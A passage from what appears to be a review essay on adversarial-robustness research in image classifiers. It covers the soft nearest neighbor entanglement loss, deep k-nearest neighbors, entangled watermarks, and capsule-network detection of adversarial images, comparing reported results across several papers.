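| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 90.25% | 91.06% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.71% | 89.90% | 2% |

The preprint also gives SVHN averages of 89.71 and 89.90 percent, which can't be right. They are higher than the best single runs, 87.63 and 88.81 percent, and identical to the CIFAR-10 averages, so they were probably put in the wrong row. The best SVHN run with the reward did score higher than the best run without it.

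These gains are small, and Frosst, Papernot and Hinton call the improvement marginal in the abstract of the conference version. They used no other regularizers, to isolate the effect of the loss, so the experiments don't show whether the reward helps a network that already uses dropout or similar methods. The gain was smallest on CIFAR-10, where the earlier layers mix the classes even without the reward, and largest on MNIST, where ordinary training separates them. Perhaps the reward helps most when ordinary training doesn't already mix the classes, but the networks also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

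Two other results support the reward. On SVHN, the entangled network began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the ordinary one, and overfitted less. On CIFAR-10, an automatic search over 64 training runs allowed either sign for $\alpha$ and settled on large negative values, which strongly reward mixing.

A later comparison that seems to favor separating classes isn't a fair one. La Grassa, Gallo and Landro (2020), in *σ²R Loss*, proposed a loss that draws each class tightly around its center near the output. They reported 91.5 percent average accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 89.9 percent for the soft nearest neighbor loss. The second figure and its baseline match the 2019 results exactly, so they appear to have copied them rather than rerun the method. They also used a different network, trained it for 300 passes through the data instead of 106, and included cropped, rotated and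 flipped copies of the images. They described the 2019 loss as pulling classes apart, although the accuracy they quoted came from pushing classes together.

### Deep k-nearest neighbors

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton expected mixed representations to help a network recognize inputs unlike its training data. They tested this with deep k-nearest neighbors (DkNN), a method that Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had introduced to judge how well the training data supports a prediction. It works on a network that has already finished training:

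1. Store the representation of every training example in every layer.
2. For a new input, find the closest training examples in each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used 75.
3. For each possible class, count the neighbors in all layers that belong to a different class.
4. Compare that count with the counts for a calibration set, a few hundred labeled examples kept out of training. The score for the class is the share of calibration examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbors.
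5. Predict the class with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers, an image has 300 neighbors. If 12 of them disagree with the predicted class, and 30 percent of the calibration images have 12 or more disagreeing neighbors, the credibility is 0.30. On MNIST, this procedure was 99.1 percent accurate, compared with 99.2 percent for the network alone. The neighbors also help explain an answer, since a person can look at the training images that support it.

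This method can still work when the classes are mixed. A normal image will then have neighbors from other classes, but so will the calibration images, so credibility depends on whether an input has fewer supporting neighbors than usual. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton reported that unusual inputs lie far from the normal data in an entangled network and so lack support.

The researchers attacked ordinary and entangled networks with increasingly large changes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and compared average credibility with accuracy. Ideally, credibility would fall as accuracy fell. The two were more closely correlated in the entangled networks, for both white-box and black-box attacks. As a check, the researchers also maximized the triplet loss, another measure of class separation, which compares each example with only one from its own class and one from another. This didn't improve the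 credibility scores on MNIST.

Other evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping neighbors together as far as possible. In one, networks trained on SVHN's house numbers are given CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary network mixes the photographs in with the digits, while the entangled one puts them in a separate cluster. In other plots, the directions that fool one network line up with those that fool a second, but only when neither is entangled. This would explain why attacks transferred less well between entangled networks.

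The pictures are suggestive, but they don't show a detection rate or a false positive rate. The paper also notes that t-SNE relies on calculations similar to those in the loss, so it is not a fully independent check.

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton explicitly said they were not claiming robustness to adversarial examples. Their attacks were designed to fool the classifier, and some black-box attackers knew that the target used the entanglement reward, but none of the attacks searched for images that would also have the right neighbors.

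*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) introduced a stronger attack on DkNN. An earlier attack by Papernot and McDaniel moved an image toward one example of the wrong class, using only the first layer. The new attack used many examples and every layer. It also replaced the yes-or-no test of whether an example counts as a neighbor with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent could follow it. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, DkNN's accuracy on MNIST was 88.9 percent under the earlier attack and 17.4 percent under the new one.

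Rejecting every input with a credibility score below 0.1 caught many of these images, but it also cut accuracy on clean digits from 98.8 to 91.2 percent and let through 28 percent of the adversarial examples. With changes of up to 0.3, 43 percent got through. The attack wasn't designed to maximize credibility, so a more determined attacker could probably do better. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors (2021)* also reports poor robustness for DkNN on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

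These results undermine DkNN as a defense, but they don't directly test the 2019 claim, because Sitawarin and Wagner attacked an ordinary network. An entangled network might have resisted the attacks better or worse.

### Does mixing make a network easier to fool?

If different classes lie close together, a small push might seem more likely to carry an image from one to another. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton looked for signs of this in a network made robust by adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples instead of clean images. Nobody had rewarded this network for mixing. They measured its entanglement on 128 MNIST test digits and compared it with an ordinary network's:

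| Layer | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected layer | 1.75 | 0.46 |
| Output scores | 0.13 | 0.21 |

They took the higher values in the convolutional layers as further support for mixing. But in the fully connected layer, which is also a hidden layer, the robust network separated the classes much more. The measurements also used a fixed temperature of 100 instead of the minimum over temperatures, so they depend on the scale of each representation. A network will look more entangled if it just keeps all its points closer together.

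Some evidence suggests such a difference in scale. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) measured how strongly a small change to an MNIST image could move its representation in the third layer. The effect was about a third as large in an adversarially trained network as in an ordinary one (9.45 versus 26.24).

The same paper comes closest to a direct test of mixing. Sitawarin and Wagner trained seven kinds of network on MNIST, one of them with the soft nearest neighbor loss, and classified images by a vote of neighbors in the third layer. They tried both signs of $\alpha$ but reported only the best setting, which separated the classes. With the neighbor vote, this network was the most accurate of the seven, at 99.4 percent, and the easiest to fool. The average change needed to fool it was 1.71 in length, compared with 2.11 for the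 ordinary network.

This fits the 2019 suspicion that tight clusters are fragile. But separation was the best setting Sitawarin and Wagner found, so the result doesn't support the idea that mixing would have made the network more robust. Separating the classes also raised accuracy without the neighbor vote, from 98.78 to 99.19 percent, a slightly larger gain than mixing had produced on MNIST in 2019. The network designs differed, and they didn't publish the results for mixing. Still, if separating and mixing classes both help, mixing itself may not explain the 2019 accuracy gains.

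### Watermarks and other uses of the formula

The most direct practical use of entanglement has been to catch people who steal models. A thief can send many inputs to a company's classifier, record its answers and train a copy on them. To prove the theft, the owner can plant a watermark, a set of secret inputs that the model answers in an unexpected way. But Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, found that a network tends to use different units for watermarks than for normal inputs. A thief who sends only normal inputs therefore copies the model's normal behavior but not the watermark.

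Their solution, which Papernot also worked on, was to entangle the two. The owner takes images of one class, adds a trigger such as a small white square, and labels them as a very different class. Training pushes the network to represent these images like real members of that class. Stolen copies gave the planted answer on more than 38 percent of watermarked inputs on average, compared with less than 10 percent for the older method. The owner's model lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average.

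Jia and colleagues argued that a thief could remove the watermark only by damaging the copy. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that a thief could remove most of the watermark with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a copy made by a plain attack gave the planted answer 39.9 percent of the time. When the thief averaged the model's answers over several altered versions of each image, that figure fell to 2.1 percent, while the copy's accuracy went from 88.7 to 87.5 percent. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival watermark, but the drop is too large to dismiss. These experiments don't test whether mixing natural classes improves accuracy or credibility, because they mix planted images with real ones for a different purpose.

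Most other work with similar formulas tries to separate classes. Supervised contrastive learning, which became a common way to train image classifiers, draws examples of the same class together and pushes other classes away. It shares the aim of the 2007 method and doesn't test the 2019 reward for mixing classes. Research on neural collapse has found that, late in training, each class's representations in the last hidden layer tend to shrink toward a single point. This agrees with the falling entanglement that Frosst, Papernot and Hinton saw at the end of their ResNet, but it doesn't show whether mixing helps in earlier layers.

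The word "entanglement" has also changed meaning. Kim and Baek (2025), in *Syntriever*, adapted the loss to train a search system that places a query close to the passages that answer it. They called this goal "entanglement", meaning tight clusters of related texts, whereas in the 2019 paper tight clusters of the same class are a sign of low entanglement.

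## Can a capsule network detect adversarial images?

Deep k-nearest neighbors checks an answer against similar training examples. A capsule network allows another check because it can redraw its input from the capsule for the class it predicts. If an attacker has tricked the network into reading a 4 as a 9, it will redraw the image from its capsule for 9s, and the result should look noticeably different from the original. Frosst, Hinton and their colleagues published three papers on this idea between 2018 and 2020. Earlier in 2018, they had made the simpler claim that capsule networks are harder to fool.

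### Are capsule networks harder to fool?

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, tested a new capsule design on smallNORB, a set of grayscale photographs of toys in five classes. Each capsule had a 4×4 matrix for an entity's pose and a separate number for the probability that the entity was present. They attacked the capsule network and an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with the fast gradient sign method and with a version that takes several smaller steps. Changes of the same size lowered the CNN's accuracy much more. The untargeted attack never pushed the capsule network's accuracy below chance, which is 20 percent, but it pushed the CNN's well below that.

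White-box attacks use a network's own gradients, so a network can look robust just because its gradients are too small to use. Hinton and colleagues found that the capsule network's gradients were about a hundred times smaller than the CNN's. The gap had been 16 orders of magnitude in a known case of false robustness, so they ruled out tiny gradients as the only cause. But the capsule network's advantage disappeared when the attacker didn't use its gradients, because images made to fool one CNN worked about as well on the capsule network as on another CNN.

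Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) disputed the claim in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained the older, 2017 type of capsule network and CNNs to nearly equal accuracy on four datasets, then measured how large a change each of four attacks needed to succeed. They concluded that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily" as CNNs.

Attacks needed a larger change to fool the capsule network than the CNN in nine of the 16 comparisons, including all four on MNIST, but a smaller one in three of the four on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer, needed a change with an average length of 0.23 for the CIFAR-10 capsule network and 0.37 for the CNN. Any general advantage for capsules was therefore doubtful by 2019, at least without a detector.

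### Detecting an attack from the redrawing

In *DARCCC*, Frosst and colleagues used the redrawing network that Sabour and colleagues had added to help with training. The detector works in three steps:

1. The capsule network assigns the image $x$ to a class, $f(x)$, and redraws it from the winning capsule, $\mathbf{v}_{f(x)}$, as $r(\mathbf{v}_{f(x)})$.
2. The detector measures the distance between the two pictures, $d(x)=\lVert r(\mathbf{v}_{f(x)})-x\rVert_2$, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels.
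3. If $d(x)$ is larger than a threshold $\theta$, the detector flags the image.

In one illustration, an attack makes the network classify a 6 and a 9 as 1s, and each reconstruction looks more like a 1 than its input does.

Frosst and colleagues set the threshold $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean images, so the detector wrongly flags about 5 percent of clean images. This false positive rate would mean about 1,300 false alarms on the 26,032 test images in SVHN. The best threshold depends on how often attacks occur, but they didn't tune theirs. They also set it without adversarial examples, so the detector isn't tailored to any particular attack.

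To find out whether capsules were necessary, Frosst and his colleagues built two CNNs with the same number of parameters as the capsule network and similar accuracy. The first divides its last hidden layer into ten groups of units, one for each class. The sum of each group is the score for its class, and the network reconstructs the image from only the highest-scoring group. This gives it class-conditional reconstruction like the capsule network's, but without capsules. The second CNN reconstructs the image from the whole layer, so its reconstruction doesn't depend directly on the predicted class.

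### Standard attacks and damaged images

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images*, Qin and colleagues tested the three networks more thoroughly. They reported the undetected rate, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. An attack that doesn't fool the classifier counts as a success for the defense, even if the detector misses it.

On MNIST, no standard PGD attack, targeted or untargeted, escaped detection on any of the three networks. This supports the redrawing test but is little evidence about capsules, since the other two networks did equally well. The Carlini-Wagner attack was harder to detect. Its untargeted version had an undetected rate of 19 percent for the capsule network, 28 percent for the CNN with class groups and 63 percent for the other CNN.

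According to the abstract, capsule networks "always perform better" than CNNs, but the detailed results include exceptions. On Fashion-MNIST, 51 percent of untargeted PGD attacks on the capsule network succeeded undetected, compared with 24 and 34 percent for the two CNNs. The capsule network was somewhat harder to fool in this test, but its detector missed more of the successful attacks.

Qin and colleagues also tested the detector on MNIST digits damaged by blur, fog, scratches or other effects rather than by an attack. With reduced contrast, the capsule network misclassified 92 percent of the digits, and the detector flagged every error. The CNNs misclassified fewer, 72 and 73 percent, but their undetected rates, the share of all digits both misclassified and unflagged, were 33 and 49 percent. Across 17 kinds of damage, the capsule network often made more errors than the CNNs, but its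 undetected rate never exceeded 4.1 percent.

### Defense-aware attacks

Frosst and colleagues had already tried an attack designed both to fool the classifier and to keep the redrawing close to the image. Qin and colleagues tested a stronger version, and the table gives their results for untargeted white-box attacks. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out attacks that failed to fool the classifier.

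| Dataset | Network | Undetected rate, standard PGD | Undetected rate, defense-aware PGD | Successful defense-aware attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule | 0% | 37.9% | 57% |
| MNIST | CNN, winning group | 0% | 87.7% | 12% |
| MNIST | CNN, whole layer | 0% | 70.5% | 26% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule | 51% | 75.5% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN, winning group | 24% | 86.0% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN, whole layer | 34% | 90.0% | 9% |
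| SVHN | Capsule | 68% | 97.5% | 1.4% |
| SVHN | CNN, winning group | 89% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| SVHN | CNN, whole layer | 92% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The capsule network did best on all three datasets, but on SVHN its detector caught only 1.4 percent of the successful attacks of this kind. The attack fooled the classifier in 98.9 percent of attempts and also escaped detection in 97.5 percent. The detector's false positive rate was 5 percent, so it was more likely to flag an ordinary photograph than a successful attack. This is possible because the attacker looks for an image that the network can redraw well.

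Qin and colleagues emphasized that attacks designed to avoid detection fooled the classifier less often. For targeted attacks on the capsule network, the drop was large only on MNIST, where the success rate fell from 86 to 51 percent. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, it fell by two percentage points or less.

They also concluded that redrawing from the predicted class alone makes detection more reliable. The comparison between the two CNNs only partly supports this. Using the winning group improved detection on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but on MNIST it raised the undetected rate from 70.5 to 87.7 percent for untargeted attacks and from 8.9 to 24.9 percent in black-box tests of the defense-aware attack. The capsule network's rate in those black-box tests was 2.4 percent, so an attacker without its parameters had little success.

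### Do the altered images still count as adversarial?

In response to the poor results on SVHN, Qin and colleagues pointed to a random sample of successful, undetected attacks meant to produce a 0. Many of the images made for the capsule network had come to look like zeros, while the images that fooled the CNNs rarely did. In their view, a detector is arguably right to let an image through if a person would also read it as a 0.

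Their results on Fashion-MNIST also suggest this. Attacks on the capsule network succeeded much more often when the original and target classes looked alike, while success against the CNNs depended much less on the pair of classes. Frosst and colleagues had seen an extreme case in 2018, when none of their attacks could make the capsule network mistake a shoe for a pair of pants.

This is a reasonable objection to the undetected rate, which counts every change of class as a mistake. But in 2019 Qin and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and didn't count how many images had changed class for human viewers. They also allowed each pixel on SVHN to change by about 25 on a 0–255 scale, which leaves more room to alter a digit than the limit of 16 in their next paper. The 97.5 percent figure therefore overstates the rate of real failures by an unknown amount.

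They also doubted that the method would work on larger photographs, because of the same problems with pixel distances and cluttered backgrounds the group had seen on CIFAR-10. They wrote that it "seems misguided" to use one class's capsule to reconstruct a whole ImageNet scene.

### Deflecting attacks

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin and colleagues made the resemblance a design goal, as Frosst had proposed in Montréal.

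They changed the network in two ways. The redrawing network now received a set of background capsules along with the winning class capsule, so that one class no longer had to account for the whole picture. They also added a training penalty that applied when the classifier put the redrawing in a different class from the original. The new defense combined three detectors, and an image had to pass all of them:

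- The global threshold detector is the DARCCC test. It flags an image that is too far from its redrawing.
- The local best detector redraws the image from every class's capsule in turn. It flags the image if a losing capsule produces a closer match than the winner.
- The cycle-consistency detector feeds the winning capsule's redrawing back into the classifier. It flags the image if the class changes.

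The cycle-consistency detector needs the new training penalty. In a network trained without the penalty, it flagged 33 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images as adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 5 percent and pixel changes limited to 8, a white-box defense-aware attack had an undetected rate of 28.9 percent against the new defense. The rates for two detectors from 2019 were 97.8 and 98.4 percent, which Qin and colleagues took from another paper instead of rerunning the methods. The older detectors did better against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, with undetected rates of 0.1 and 0 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the new defense.

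Most of the improvement against the defense-aware attack came from the classifier. The attack produced the target class in 46.8 percent of attempts, while attacks on the two older systems almost always succeeded. Out of 100 attempts, about 18 fooled the new classifier but set off a detector and 29 went undetected, so the detectors missed about 62 percent of the successful attacks. Detection was much better than in the 2019 result on SVHN, but still far from reliable.

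To test deflection, Qin and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read the digits in 1,500 SVHN images, with five people labeling each one. Some images were clean, some had fooled the capsule network without being detected, and others had fooled a standard CNN of almost the same design. People read 69.7 percent of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network as the target digit, compared with 14.3 percent of the black-box attacks on the CNN.

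This is the best evidence for deflection, since the judges didn't know the purpose of the study. It's less clear what the percentage measures. The description of the study implies that Qin and colleagues counted only images on which all five people agreed, but their conclusion describes the figure as a share of all undetected black-box attacks. If they left out the images people disagreed about, the true share is lower. The comparison network was an ordinary CNN rather than an adversarially trained one, which would have been a harder test. Without that test, the study can't show whether deflection comes from capsules or from robust training more generally.

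Deflection was weaker for white-box attacks, where fewer of the undetected images looked like the target digit. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues selected one convincing example for each class, using a limit of 25 instead of 8. They acknowledged that the altered photographs didn't reliably resemble the target class, although these were harder to identify than clean photographs. An image that people can't identify is no longer a clear adversarial example, but it doesn't convincingly resemble the target class either.

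### Independent tests

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, tested the 2019 detector with an attack designed for capsule networks. In their experiments on Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network's undetected rate was 78.2 percent under the earlier kind of defense-aware attack and 86.1 percent under theirs. The CNN with class groups had a rate of 81.2 percent, so the capsule network no longer did better than a CNN with the same kind of detector. It still did better than the CNN that used the whole layer, which had a rate of 92.1 percent.

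The detector also did worse on MNIST in Gu and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. Standard PGD, which never escaped the detector in 2019, had an undetected rate of 33.1 percent. The earlier defense-aware attack reached 57.8 percent, up from 37.9 in the original tests, and the new attack reached 67.1. Differences in training or attack settings may explain part of this gap, but the original figures look optimistic. Some of the altered images in the new tests looked like the target class, so the argument about resemblance applies to these results too.

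They also attacked capsule networks without the detector. On CIFAR-10, a standard attack reduced a capsule network's accuracy to 17.3 percent and an ordinary CNN's to zero. Their own attack reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.8 percent. They suspected that routing had hidden the gradients that standard attacks follow. Hinton and colleagues had tried to rule out this problem for their design in 2018.

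Gu and colleagues didn't conclude that either architecture was more robust. The capsule networks still kept slightly more accuracy under attack, but they also had more parameters, and a better attack might remove the remaining lead. In their tests, adversarial training nearly removed the lead on CIFAR-10 and reversed it on SVHN. The adversarially trained CNN kept 43.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.1 percent for the best capsule network, and led by 36.1 to 34.9 percent on SVHN.

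### Which parts of a capsule network help?

In another 2021 paper, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu tested the components of a capsule network one at a time. They looked at stretched and rotated digits, overlapping digits, and how neatly the capsules encode properties such as slant. They left out adversarial attacks because the contest between attacks and defenses made a firm conclusion difficult.

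Gu and colleagues found that the 2017 comparison on stretched and rotated digits had used a weak CNN. A simpler CNN that averages each feature over the whole image scored 94 percent, compared with 79 percent for the capsule network. Routing reduced accuracy on this task, from 93.6 to 90.1 percent in a simplified capsule network. It helped with overlapping digits, although a CNN with larger filters did better. Class-conditional reconstruction made the encoding neater, and they could add it to an ordinary CNN, so the redrawing test used for detection doesn't require capsules.

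Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, did test adversarial attacks, though only standard ones. They compared a deep capsule network with ResNet20, a 20-layer CNN. Under the PGD attack, the capsule network kept 37 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ResNet20 kept 1 percent. On German traffic signs, the capsule network kept 50 percent and ResNet20 kept 19 percent. But on MNIST, the capsule network fell to 1 percent while ResNet20 kept 87 percent. The limit on pixel changes for CIFAR-10 was very small, a little over 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, compared with the 8 that Qin and colleagues had used.

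The Carlini-Wagner results that Marchisio and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 in 2023 contradict those of Michels and colleagues from 2019. In the 2023 study, the attack needed a change almost three times as large to fool the capsule network as to fool ResNet20 (0.34 against 0.12), whereas in the 2019 study the capsule network needed the smaller change. The two studies used different networks, and the 2023 study ran only a short version of the attack. The ranking changes between datasets and studies, so "capsule networks are more robust" is too broad a claim to be useful.

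Marchisio and colleagues also concluded that routing contributes little to robustness. Removing it reduced the success rate of Carlini-Wagner attacks from 87 to 74 percent on MNIST and from 99 to 84 percent on traffic signs. Under PGD, routing seemed to help slightly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the evidence that it does harm is limited to some attacks. Qin and colleagues had already used only a single round of routing in their deflecting network for SVHN. In the 2017 procedure, a single round leaves all the shares equal, so agreement between capsules did not affect how the network combined their predictions.
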